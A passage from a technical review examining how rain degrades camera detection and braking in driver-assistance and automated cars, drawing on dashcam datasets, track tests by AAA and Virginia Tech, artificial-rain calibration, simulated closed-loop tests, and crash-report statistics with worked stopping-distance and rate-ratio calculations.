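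These results are good evidence against the common assumption that any rain harms detection, but much weaker evidence about heavy rain. BDD100K uses a single rain label for light rain, heavy rain, windshields covered in drops and at least one street where the rain seems to have stopped. The decrease in Weber contrast in the dashcam images was not statistically significant, whereas contrast fell by up to 70% in the controlled 38 mm/h rain described earlier, so much of the dashcam rain was probably far lighter. The rainy and dry images also show different streets and traffic, so easier scenes in the rainy group could hide a real loss.

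*A Study on the Impact of Rain on Object Detection for Automotive Applications* (Geever, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) evaluated four object detectors, a segmentation network (which assigns a type to every pixel) and a text reader on images from a controlled rain test, with other conditions kept as constant as possible. The effect of rain varied between models and grew with distance. Average precision over mixed dashcam images may therefore hide losses among distant objects, though the rain in the controlled test may also have been heavier than in those images.

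Rain reduced the average performance of older detectors modestly. In *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles*, Hnewa and Radha (2020) found that it lowered mean average precision (the average over object types) by 2% for YOLOv3 and 5% for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, so its result is mainly of historical interest.

### Artificial rain in Austria

Li, Bamminger and colleagues at Graz University of Technology tested a commercial driving camera on a moving car in *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance* (2023). They used an outdoor rain plant at St. Valentin, Austria, which was 100 m long and 6 m wide and produced rain at 25 and 100 mm/h. The car had its wipers on and carried a Mobileye camera, whose built-in software outputs the positions of other vehicles. In about 280 runs, other cars accelerated, braked, changed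 lanes or cut in ahead of the test car, while a separate reference system on its roof recorded their actual positions.

Li and colleagues focused on lateral error, the difference between a car's true and reported sideways position. They did not measure how often the camera missed a car. The table gives the average error, the width of the range containing the middle half of the errors, and the number of outliers.

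| Condition | Average error (m) | Middle-half range (m) | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.019 | 0.154 | 140 |
| Day, wet road, no rain falling | 0.111 | 0.154 | 187 |
| Day, 25 mm/h | 0.010 | 0.201 | 173 |
| Day, 100 mm/h | 0.030 | 0.238 | 162 |
| Night with lighting, dry | 0.064 | 0.140 | 217 |
| Night with lighting, 25 mm/h | 0.088 | 0.171 | 265 |

By day, the spread of errors grew by 55% from dry conditions to rain of 100 mm/h. The average error hardly changed, and the small differences between dry and rainy days are no larger than the precision of the reference system, about 3 cm. A wet road with no rain falling produced the largest average error, which Li and colleagues attribute to reflections and glare. Outliers are hard to compare because box plots normally define them relative to the spread, so fewer points may count as outliers as the spread grows.

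Li and colleagues report that the average error was 4.6 times as large on a rainy night as on a dry day. Most of that increase was associated with darkness, since the average error on a dry night was already 3.4 times that on a dry day. Even the largest average error in the table, 11 cm, is small compared with the width of a lane.

A modern camera with working wipers can therefore track nearby cars quite accurately in very intense rain. The test does not show how far away the camera would first detect a pedestrian, because all the targets were vehicles and the rain plant was too short for Li and colleagues to measure how rain affects detection at long range.

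### Detection distance on the Virginia track

A team at Virginia Tech drove towards a parked target in the rain and recorded how detection changed with distance. Their paper, *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), defines a measure of the same name (PCD), which is the farthest distance at which a detector meets a chosen standard of reliability.

For each image, they multiply the IoU of the detector's box by its confidence score. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7 therefore gets a quality of 0.56. They fit a smooth curve to show how average quality changes with distance. A statistical test then finds the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes, and each stretch between those points gets its own standard deviation. Assuming that quality at each distance follows a normal distribution, they calculate the probability that it exceeds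 a chosen value:

PCD = the largest distance x at which P(quality at x > q) > p

Here q is the minimum acceptable quality and p is the required probability of exceeding it. Suppose q is 0.5 and two detectors each have an average quality of 0.6 at 60 m, with quality normally distributed. The first has a standard deviation of 0.1 and exceeds q with a probability of 84%. The second has a standard deviation of 0.3 and exceeds q with a probability of 63%. If p is 70%, only the first detector passes at 60 m. Both pass if p is 50%, because the result then depends only on whether the average exceeds q.

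A weakness of the formula is that it returns the farthest distance that passes, even if the detector fails somewhere nearer. Jiang and colleagues also compute an average PCD over many combinations of q and p, so that the result does not depend on a single choice.

The images come from the Virginia Smart Roads, where towers spray rain over more than 200 m of test track. The set contains 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian, taken from 4 to 250 m away in four conditions: clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights. People checked every image and marked the target. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the water. The poncho created a "halo" that made the dummy easier to see, so the team left it on in the dry runs too.

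The table gives the average PCD of five detectors in metres. None had any extra training for rain.

| Detector | Target | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | Car | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | Car | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| DyHead | Car | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
| YOLOX | Car | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
| GLIP | Car | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |
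| Deformable DETR | Pedestrian | 25 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Grounding DINO | Pedestrian | 22 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| DyHead | Pedestrian | 22 | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| YOLOX | Pedestrian | 14 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| GLIP | Pedestrian | 27 | 35 | 24 | 14 |

Daytime rain shortened the average detection distance for the car by 7% to 45%, depending on the detector. For the pedestrian, the distance fell by 7% to 44% with four of the five detectors but rose by 26% with GLIP. These averages include very strict settings of q and p, so an average of 25 m does not mean that the detector failed to detect anyone beyond 25 m. The averages are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating the distance at which a car would brake.

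Detection distances were much shorter still at night, but Jiang and colleagues did not record any clear nights for comparison, so darkness could account for most of the loss. Streetlights increased the detection distance for the car with four of the five detectors but reduced it for the pedestrian with all five.

Average precision and PCD sometimes moved in opposite directions. From the clear day to the rainy day, Grounding DINO's AP50:95 for the pedestrian rose from 0.071 to 0.103, while its average PCD fell from 22 to 13 m. On the rainy night, DyHead had a higher AP50 for the car than GLIP (0.362 against 0.288), but GLIP was reliable out to 37 m and DyHead only to 22 m. GLIP's boxes had higher scores that varied less with distance, which matters for tracking software that needs several matching detections in a row.

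The pedestrian results for the rainy day need some caution. The median distance to the dummy was 156 m in those images, compared with 106 m on the clear day. Few rainy-day images show it at the short distances where the detectors succeeded, which may partly explain GLIP's surprising gain. Jiang and colleagues also kept only the highest-scoring box of the right type in each image, so the test does not measure how often a detector would report a pedestrian who was not there.

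The rain rate is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues give it as 64 mm/h in their main text, which is violent rain on the WMO scale, but their supplement lists nominal rates of 20 and 40 mm/h. They cite the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024) for the 64 mm/h, yet its abstract gives measured averages of 21 and 40 mm/h on the same track. The lower rates look more likely to be right.

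That earlier study found larger losses with some cameras. At 40 mm/h, the long-range and short-range cameras lost at least 60% of their detection range. A driver-assistance camera with a built-in detector lost only 20%, and the researchers suggest that its specialised detection model may explain the difference. If so, the losses measured with general-purpose detectors overstate the loss in a production system. However, this camera could detect only the car, so its result provides no evidence about pedestrians.

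### Lane markings

A lane detector usually outputs a curve or a set of points along each line, or labels every pixel that belongs to a marking. The car steers by this output, so small errors matter. The dashcam study, the Graz test and both studies on the Virginia track measured only the detection of road users, so their results do not apply to lane detection. A car on a wet road remains visible through its shape and lights, but a painted line depends on its contrast with the road surface.

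The clearest evidence on lanes comes from *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), a study by the American motoring organisation AAA. AAA tested four popular crossovers with lane keeping and automatic emergency braking, using a high-pressure jet on the roof to spray water at the windshield in front of the camera. Lane keeping was ineffective in 69% of runs at 72 km/h, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

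That is a high failure rate for a system that steers the car, but it was measured on cars that are now five years old. The jet also reproduced only the water on the glass, not the haze, spray and reflections of a rainy road. Because the jet does not correspond to a natural rain rate, the test does not show how hard it would have to rain for lane keeping to fail as often.

### How far to trust artificial rain

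Artificial rain lets researchers repeat the same scene wet and dry, but the rainfall intensity set at the facility may not match the rain that falls. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the ROADVIEW project at CARISSMA in Germany and PAVIN in France.

| Site | Nominal rate (mm/h) | Measured rate (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
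| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

At CARISSMA, the actual rain rate was 13% below the nominal rate at the lowest setting and 38% below it at the highest. A graph of detection against nominal rain rate would therefore make a camera look more robust to rain than it is.

Two rain fields with the same measured rate can differ in drop size. By the fall-speed formula given earlier, 1 mm drops fall at 3.4 m/s and 2 mm drops at 5.7 m/s. At the same rain rate, the air therefore holds 1.7 times as much water when the drops are 1 mm. The smaller drops also have twice the cross-sectional area per unit volume of water, so they block about 3.4 times as much light in total. A nozzle may not produce the same mixture of drop sizes as natural rain.

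In a lidar experiment reviewed by Xia's team, Montalban and colleagues varied artificial rain from 20 to 120 mm/h. The number of laser points returning from a target fell as the rain got heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. Montalban's team attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles between settings, which altered the size and distribution of the drops. Camera tests in artificial rain could contain the same kind of artefact.

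Xia and colleagues propose describing artificial rain by the natural rain it most resembles along the sensor's line of sight. They count the drops of each size and speed at many points in the rain field and compare these counts with a library of about 10,000 measurements of real rain. The comparison gives each possible line of sight an equivalent rain rate, an uncertainty band and a score for how realistic its drops are. Finally, they check whether a lidar responds to a target along the line of sight as it does in natural rain, and correct the result if necessary.

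They tried this at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m. The two paths they preferred had equivalent rain rates of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h. On the WMO scale, the first is heavy rain and the second moderate, though both paths cross the same small area. The difference is much larger than the uncertainties, so the choice of path matters a good deal.

The framework has not yet been validated for cameras. The check against natural rain used the number and strength of lidar returns, and a rain path that matches natural rain on those measures may not reproduce the streaks or loss of contrast in a camera image. The test area was also much shorter than the distances at which detectors begin to fail on the Virginia track. Water on the windshield would need a separate test, since it may affect a camera more than the rain between the camera and the target.

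International standards give relatively little guidance on how to simulate rain. According to Xia and colleagues, ISO 34502 and ISO 34503 require tests of automated driving to specify the road, traffic, environment and moving objects, and treat weather, visibility and road surface condition as key elements. An ISO working group is developing methods for testing sensors in bad weather, building on a draft standard for automotive lidar, ISO/DIS 13228. Xia and colleagues find no unified specification for simulated rain, and most experimenters describe it by the rain-making device's setting, a nominal rate or a weather category.

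Sensors can also be tested in natural rain at a fixed site. *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024), from the UK's Met Office and National Physical Laboratory, describes a site at Cardington where cameras, lidars and radars recorded known targets at various distances for about two years, next to a network of weather instruments. Such a site combines natural raindrops with measured rain rates, which neither the dashcam images nor the rain plants do. However, its operators cannot produce heavy rain on demand, and its stationary sensors are not exposed to the extra water and wind that hit a moving car.

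## From late detection to late braking

Late detection does not always lead to a crash. A car that first detects a stopped vehicle at 50 m instead of 100 m may still stop comfortably, depending on its speed, how soon its brakes act and how well its tyres grip. Rain reduces grip as well as visibility, so a collision on a wet road is not by itself evidence that the cameras failed.

### Stopping distance

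Suppose a car travelling at speed v detects a stationary obstacle in its path. For a short time t, while the planner reacts and the brakes build up pressure, the car keeps its speed and covers a distance v·t. It then slows at a constant rate a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so the braking distance is v/2 × v/a, or v²/(2a). In total:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

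This example assumes a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), a delay of 0.5 s, and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. These values are illustrative, since grip depends on the tyres, the road surface and the depth of water.

dry road: 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 7) = 10 + 28.6 = 38.6 m

wet road: 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

If the car detects the obstacle at 80 m, it stops in time on both roads, with 30 m to spare on the wet one. If it detects the obstacle at 45 m, it stops on the dry road with about 6 m to spare but hits the obstacle on the wet one. Braking at a rate a over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by 2·a·s, so for a detection distance d:

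impact speed = √(v² − 2a · (d − v·t))

On the wet road, the car has 45 − 10 = 35 m left to brake, and it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 350), or about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Neither the shorter detection distance nor the poorer grip alone would have caused this crash. The drop from 80 to 45 m is realistic, because the worst detector on the Virginia track detected a car at a 45% shorter distance in daytime rain.

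The table gives the impact speed for other detection distances, with the same inputs.

| Detection distance | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | stops | stops |
| 45 m | stops | 7 m/s |
| 40 m | stops | 10 m/s |
| 35 m | 7 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 30 m | 11 m/s | 14 m/s |
| 20 m | 16 m/s | 17 m/s |

The first few metres of lost detection distance raise the impact speed the most. On the wet road, the car stops just in time if it detects the obstacle at 50 m. If it detects the obstacle at 45 m, it hits it at 7 m/s, and at 40 m the impact speed rises by only another 3 m/s, to 10 m/s, because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows. Grip matters less when detection is very late, since the car has travelled much of the distance to the obstacle before the brakes act.

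A longer delay has a similar effect. If rain makes detection of the obstacle intermittent, the planner may delay braking, and at 20 m/s the car travels another 10 m in every extra half-second. With a delay of 1 s instead of 0.5 s, a car that detects the obstacle at 45 m hits it at 7 m/s even on the dry road.

A small reduction in speed can be enough to prevent the crash. Setting the stopping distance equal to d and solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop:

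v = −a·t + √(a²·t² + 2·a·d)

For a detection distance of 45 m on the wet road, this is 18.9 m/s, or 68 km/h. The car in the example was travelling only 4 km/h faster.

All these figures are for a stationary obstacle. If the car ahead is moving steadily at 10 m/s, the closing speed is also 10 m/s, and the gap needed on the wet road falls from 50 m to 15 m. The camera therefore has to detect stopped vehicles from much farther away than moving ones. A pedestrian, however, may step into the road when the car is already close, so early detection would be impossible even in clear weather.

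Designers usually delay automatic emergency braking until a collision is likely, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. In an AAA test, a Buick Enclave travelling at 40 km/h warned of a stopped car from 45 m away but did not brake until it was 12 m away. The detection distance of such a system could therefore shrink considerably without making it brake later.

### Water on the windshield only

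AAA's 2021 test included that Buick and three other 2020-model crossovers, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. AAA drove them in daylight on dry asphalt, on closed streets at a speedway in Fontana, California. A pump in the cargo area sprayed one litre of water per minute over the whole windshield while the wipers ran continuously at medium speed.

AAA compares the spray to moderate or heavy rain but gives no rain rate. A litre per minute on a windshield of about 1.2 m² amounts to 50 mm of water per hour. A moving windshield collects more rain than a roadside gauge, so the equivalent natural rate would be lower.

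In the braking test, a driver approached a soft dummy car at a steady 25 or 35 mph (40 or 56 km/h) and did not touch the brakes. AAA planned four dry runs and four runs with spray for each car at each speed, but would stop after two if both ended in a substantial impact. The collision rates it published were 0% at 25 mph and 17% at 35 mph in the dry, and 17% and 33% with spray. The table gives the number of collisions and runs for each car.

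| Car | 25 mph, dry | 25 mph, spray | 35 mph, dry | 35 mph, spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

AAA stopped the RAV4's sprayed runs at 25 mph after two collisions, so the cars made only 10 of the 12 planned sprayed runs at that speed. The published collision rate of 17% matches two collisions in 12 runs, but the rate over the 10 actual runs is 20%.

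The effect came mostly from one car, the RAV4, which had five of the six collisions with spray. The Buick did no worse with spray than in the dry, and the Santa Fe hit nothing. Over both speeds, the cars had 6 collisions in 22 runs with spray and 2 in 24 dry runs. If spray had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often cars in general would crash in rain.

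The RAV4's individual runs are more informative. AAA recorded the distances at which the car gave its first warning and began braking, converted here to metres.

| RAV4 run | Warning | Braking began | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, dry (average of 4) | 23.0 m | 17.6 m | none |
| 25 mph, spray, run 1 | 23.8 m | 17.8 m | 19 km/h |
| 25 mph, spray, run 2 | 23.6 m | 7.2 m | 12 km/h |
| 35 mph, dry (average of 4) | 39.3 m | 23.5 m | none |
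| 35 mph, spray, run 1 | 35.7 m | 22.9 m | none |
| 35 mph, spray, run 2 | 40.7 m | 23.6 m | 5 km/h |
| 35 mph, spray, run 3 | 38.5 m | 23.7 m | 6 km/h |
| 35 mph, spray, run 4 | 40.1 m | 23.3 m | 36 km/h |

Late first detection does not explain these collisions, because the warnings came at almost the same distance with and without spray. The one run with a clearly later warning was also the only sprayed run in which the RAV4 stopped in time. Braking began late only in the second run at 25 mph, at 7.2 m instead of the usual 17.6 m.

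In the worst run, at 35 mph, the car began braking at the normal distance but braked too weakly. The speeds and distances imply an average deceleration of about 3 m/s², compared with about 5 m/s² in the dry runs, although the asphalt was just as dry. AAA counted braking as started once deceleration passed 0.1 g (about 1 m/s²), so the car may have braked lightly at first and hard only later.

The two slow impacts in the 35 mph tests are much weaker evidence. In the dry runs at that speed, the RAV4 stopped only 10 to 23 cm short of the dummy, so a tiny change in braking was enough to cause contact. AAA describes 35 mph as near the upper limit at which such systems can avoid a collision. It also tested the cars with bugs and dirt stamped on the windshield, and they hit nothing in 24 runs, fewer collisions than with clean glass. Small differences in the collision counts should therefore be interpreted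 with caution.

AAA's test design is useful because it separates the effect of rain on visibility from its effect on tyre grip. According to *Rained Out*, AAA's press release on the test, the water did not reach the pavement or the tyres, so a wet road cannot explain the RAV4's weak braking. None of the cars warned that their view was impaired or switched off their assistance systems.

The same design leaves out the longer braking distance on a wet road. AAA also left the radar sensors dry, partly because their positions differed from car to car and partly because it expected rain to have little effect on them. After the test, it found that the Tiguan's emergency braking used only radar and excluded that car from the braking results.

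Radar may have helped the other three cars too, which would explain why their warning distances barely changed. The RAV4's radar may also have triggered the warning while full braking had to wait for the camera to confirm the target, but AAA's measurements are not enough to test this. The radar stayed dry in these tests, and a camera-only system would have had no radar to rely on, so the collision rates may understate its risk.

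The lane-keeping test is better evidence about cameras, since radar cannot detect painted lines. The cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 sprayed runs at 45 mph, the 69% that AAA reports. The Tiguan drifted out of its lane in all four runs, though it had stayed in its lane in the dry. The RAV4 left the lane in two of four runs with spray and one of four without. The Buick swung from side to side farther and more often with spray. The Santa Fe kept too far left at first but then drove much as it had in the dry.

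### Later track tests

Emergency braking has improved a lot since AAA tested those cars. AAA (2024) compared vehicles from model years 2017 to 2024 and added runs at 45 and 55 mph, speeds that most braking tests leave out. It tested an older and a newer model from the same carmaker on the same day, with five runs at each speed up to 45 mph and three at 55 mph. Carey reports in *Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New* that the 2024 models avoided every collision at speeds up to 35 mph, whereas the 2017 and 2018 models avoided 51%.

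The 2020 cars hit the dummy in 17% of dry runs at 35 mph, and the 2024 models do better in dry conditions. The 33% collision rate with spray therefore probably overstates the rate for a new car. However, the 2024 test compared generations of cars and did not compare wet and dry conditions, and an improvement in good weather may not carry over fully to rain.

AAA also repeated its night-time tests of braking for pedestrians, and the share of impacts avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. High-visibility clothing helped some systems but stopped others from detecting the pedestrian at all. These results apply to darkness and cannot replace tests in rain.

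Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their safety ratings, added rain to its assessment in 2026 but does not test it on a track. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes "robustness layers", which are changes to a standard test such as a different target speed, a dark road or bad weather. The programme checks variations in driving and target movement with physical tests chosen at random, but relies on the carmaker's own data for rain, fog and dirt.

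*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* notes that these data often come from public roads. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) lists what manufacturers should submit, including sensor specifications, the dataset, the method and evidence of how well the system classifies objects.

The standard for rain is also fairly lenient. A carmaker must show that the function remains available, but Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance, so a car could meet the requirement even if it brakes later in rain than in the dry.

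Together, the robustness layers account for about 10% of the score for frontal and lane-departure collisions, and they will not apply to low-speed collisions until a revision planned for 2029. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can still get a moderate to good rating with limited robustness, and that the programme is not fully independent where it relies on manufacturers' evidence.

Euro NCAP is cautious about rain tests for practical reasons. A consumer test must be repeatable at different laboratories, and artificial rain is hard to standardise. Its early research suggests, however, that dry tests under ideal conditions are not enough. Some cars that scored well in a simple pedestrian or cyclist test braked much less effectively after testers added a few traffic cones or a parked car.

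### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Counting missed objects in dashcam images, as Brophy and colleagues did, is an open-loop test. The software receives a fixed series of images, which its output cannot change. If a planner commands braking too late, the recording still shows the road as the original driver saw it, including the effects of that driver's braking.

In a closed-loop test, the system's output controls the car, and the next image depends on the car's new position. If the system does nothing for half a second at 20 m/s, the obstacle is 10 m closer and looks larger. It may be easier to detect, but there is less room to stop. AAA's braking test was closed-loop, with a real car on a real road.

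Open-loop tests are cheap, can use real photographs of rain, and give every system the same images. They show whether the software makes errors, but not whether those errors affect the driving. Missing a pedestrian for two frames may have no effect on the car's path, while a small error in every frame can slowly steer the car out of its lane.

A closed-loop simulation can show such consequences without putting anyone at risk, but it has to generate views that no camera recorded. Its results are only as realistic as those images and the simulated behaviour of other road users.

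### Simulated rain in a closed loop

Wang and colleagues built GSRAIN, whose raindrop formulas appeared earlier, partly to make closed-loop tests in rain possible. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids. Software adjusts their position, shape, colour and opacity until they reproduce photographs of the street. It can then draw the street from a new viewpoint, such as a car's position after it has braked or changed course.

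GSRAIN adds rain to this model in two parts. Near the camera, it fills a box 6 m on each side with falling drops, also made of ellipsoids. It draws their sizes at random from the distribution for the chosen rain rate, moves them at each time step and replaces those that leave the box. There are 271 drops per cubic metre at 1.2 mm/h, 1,190 at 8.5 mm/h and 1,710 at 12 mm/h. Much larger ellipsoids, each with 5% opacity, form the haze up to 60 m ahead.

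The second part changes the look of the whole scene. A neural network edits photographs of the dry street to add wet surfaces, reflections and duller light, and GSRAIN rebuilds the street from the edited images. The network also receives the direction each surface faces, which helps it place reflections on the ground. It compares neighbouring camera views to keep the road's colour consistent. Wang's team prepared 322 images for training and testing this network, half clear and half rainy.

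The calibration to measured rain covers the drops and haze, up to 13 mm/h, but not the repainted background. Wang and colleagues used a 50 ms exposure for their example at 8.5 mm/h. By the formulas given earlier, an average drop of 0.8 mm then leaves a 14 cm streak with an opacity of only about 0.6%, so most of the visible change probably comes from the haze and the repainting. GSRAIN does not model drops on the lens or a loss of tyre grip.

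For the driving tests, Wang and colleagues connected these scenes to HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, and let UniAD drive. UniAD is an end-to-end research system that takes camera images and outputs points along a planned path.

The tests covered two scenarios, each in clear weather and at three rain rates. In the first, another car cut in ahead of UniAD, with both cars starting at 5 m/s, 10 m apart. In the second, UniAD approached a stationary car at 10 m/s from 40 m away. The table gives the published result for each of the eight conditions. The comfort score is the share of frames in which acceleration and turning stayed within set limits.

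| Scenario | Rain rate | Collision | Lowest time to collision | Planned points that would cause a collision | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Clear | No | 0.110 s | 8.9% | 0.500 |
| Cut-in | 1.2 mm/h | No | 0.151 s | 8.9% | 0.571 |
| Cut-in | 8.5 mm/h | Yes | 0 s | – | – |
| Cut-in | 12.0 mm/h | Yes | 0 s | – | – |
| Stationary car | Clear | No | 0.246 s | 7.1% | 0.881 |
| Stationary car | 1.2 mm/h | No | 0.263 s | 7.5% | 0.875 |
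| Stationary car | 8.5 mm/h | No | 0.175 s | 4.9% | 0.854 |
| Stationary car | 12.0 mm/h | No | 0.253 s | 7.3% | 0.805 |

In the cut-in scenario, UniAD generally drove faster between the first and fourth seconds in rain than in clear weather. Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulated rain made the model less able to perceive the risk. UniAD collided at the two higher rain rates but at neither of the lower levels, which fits that explanation.

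UniAD was already driving dangerously in clear weather. A time to collision of 0.110 s means the cars were about a tenth of a second from contact, so even a small disturbance could have changed the result.

UniAD also seems to have had enough room to stop. With the illustrative wet-road inputs used above, a car travelling at 5 m/s stops within 5 m, half the initial gap. The gap may have shrunk as the other car moved across, but a failure to brake still seems a more likely cause of the crashes than a lack of distance. A more cautious system might have stopped in time with the same degraded images.

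The results for the stationary car are weaker evidence that rain affects safety. UniAD started 40 m away and needed about 15 m to stop by the same formula, so it could detect the car quite late and still stop in time. It braked and accelerated later in rain than in clear weather, and its comfort score fell steadily as the rain rate rose. Yet the minimum time to collision was slightly longer at 12 mm/h than in clear weather. It was shortest at 8.5 mm/h, but the share of planned points that would have caused a collision was also lowest at that rate. If rain had a consistent effect on safety here, these measures should have agreed better.

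Wang and colleagues tested one driving system in two scenarios, which is far too little to estimate a crash rate or the rain rate at which driving becomes unsafe. They report a single result for each condition, and because GSRAIN places drops at random, another run at the same rain rate could end differently. They tested nothing above 12 mm/h, so the results do not extend to downpours. The experiment does show that changing only the images can turn a near miss into a collision in a closed loop.

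In a separate open-loop test at two simulated intersections, Wang and colleagues ran two small object detectors, YOLOv10n and YOLO26n. For a pale car close to the camera, both detectors' confidence stayed near 0.85 at every rain rate. For a darker car farther away, confidence fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.4, and at 12 mm/h YOLO26n classified the car as a truck. The misclassification might hardly affect braking, because an automated vehicle should stop for either. The drop in confidence could be more serious, since a system with a cut-off of 0.5 would discard the detection and not brake in response to it.

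## Rainfall and near-collisions on public roads

In the simulated cut-in described above, Wang and colleagues changed only the camera input, and a near miss became a collision. On a public road, rain also affects grip, traffic and other drivers, so even a clear rise in near-collisions would not prove that camera failures were the cause.

The public evidence does not yet establish the size of any rise in near-collisions during rain. Most of it is crash reports that state the weather but not how far the cars drove in it, and most of the automated cars in those reports carry radar and lidar. None of the studies below gives a rate of near-collisions by rain intensity for a camera-only fleet.

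### Exposure and the rate ratio

Exposure is the distance or time driven in a given condition. Take an invented fleet that drives 8% of its distance in rain and has 143 near-collisions, 20 of them in rain. Only 14% of its near-collisions happened in rain, which may sound reassuring, but the fleet did only 8% of its driving there. Dividing each count by its share of the distance gives the rate ratio:

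rate ratio = (20 ÷ 8) ÷ (123 ÷ 92) = 1.9

Per kilometre, the fleet had 1.9 times as many near-collisions in rain as in dry weather.

Twenty events is a small number, so chance could have shifted the result a good deal. If the events are independent, a standard approximation gives the 95% interval by dividing and multiplying the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/123)) = 1.6

The interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.0. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 rainy events, so recording more dry driving would hardly narrow the interval.

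The interval is also calculated as if the 8% share of distance were exactly right. With the same 143 near-collisions, other shares give very different ratios.

| Share of distance driven in rain | Rate ratio |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.9 |
| 8% | 1.9 |
| 14% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.65 |

Estimating the near-collision rate separately for each rain intensity requires far more data. Suppose 4 of the 20 rainy near-collisions happened in rain above 10 mm/h, where the fleet drove 0.8% of its distance. The rate would then be 3.7 times the dry-weather rate, but with an uncertainty interval from 1.4 to 10.

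Rain can also affect which events the researchers count. The earlier stopping-distance example assumed maximum decelerations of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. A filter that selects braking harder than 6 m/s² would then find no near-collisions on the wet road. A filter based on time to collision, if it relies on the car's own cameras, would miss any near-collision with something the cameras never detected. Both errors make driving in rain look safer than it is.

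### Crash reports that state the weather

Most of the data on automated car crashes in the United States comes from two official sources. California requires companies that test these cars to report their collisions, and NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal reporting rule, covers both automated driving systems (ADS, Levels 3 to 5) and driver assistance. California's form has included fields for weather, lighting and road surface only since 2017, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021).

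In the California reports examined in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), 2.8% of crashes happened in rain and 3% on wet roads. The share in rain was similar among the 1,477 ADS crashes in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) and in a sample from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). Abdel-Aty and Ding also collected data on about 35,100 crashes of human-driven cars in California.

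| Sample | Crashes | In rain | On a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, ADS | 1,477 | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Abdel-Aty and Ding, ADS in California | 548 | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| Abdel-Aty and Ding, human drivers in California | about 35,100 | 5.2% | 10.3% |

Allowing for chance, the rain share of each ADS sample could be anywhere between about 2% and 5%, so the two agree well. Neither share shows whether rain is dangerous for these cars, because that depends on how much of their driving was in rain. A share of 3% would mean that rain made no difference if the fleet drove 3% of its distance in rain, but that the crash rate in rain was about three times the dry rate if it drove only 1%. *Initial Indications* acknowledges that there were no data on the weather in which the companies operated their cars.

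The early fleets may have driven little in rain. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* analysed 168 California crashes, of which 95% took place in San Francisco, Mountain View and Palo Alto, and over 76% between May and November. Most of that region's rain falls in winter. However, the crash dates are only indirect evidence of when the cars were driving.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types between automated and human-driven cars. This comparison doesn't need the missing mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. Jang identified 2,450 separate incidents from 3,773 filings. He states that a difference in the mix does not show which group crashes more often. The same caution applies to differences in the mix of weather conditions.

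Jang cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Calculating the same figure for rain would also require Waymo to publish how many of those miles its cars drove in rain.

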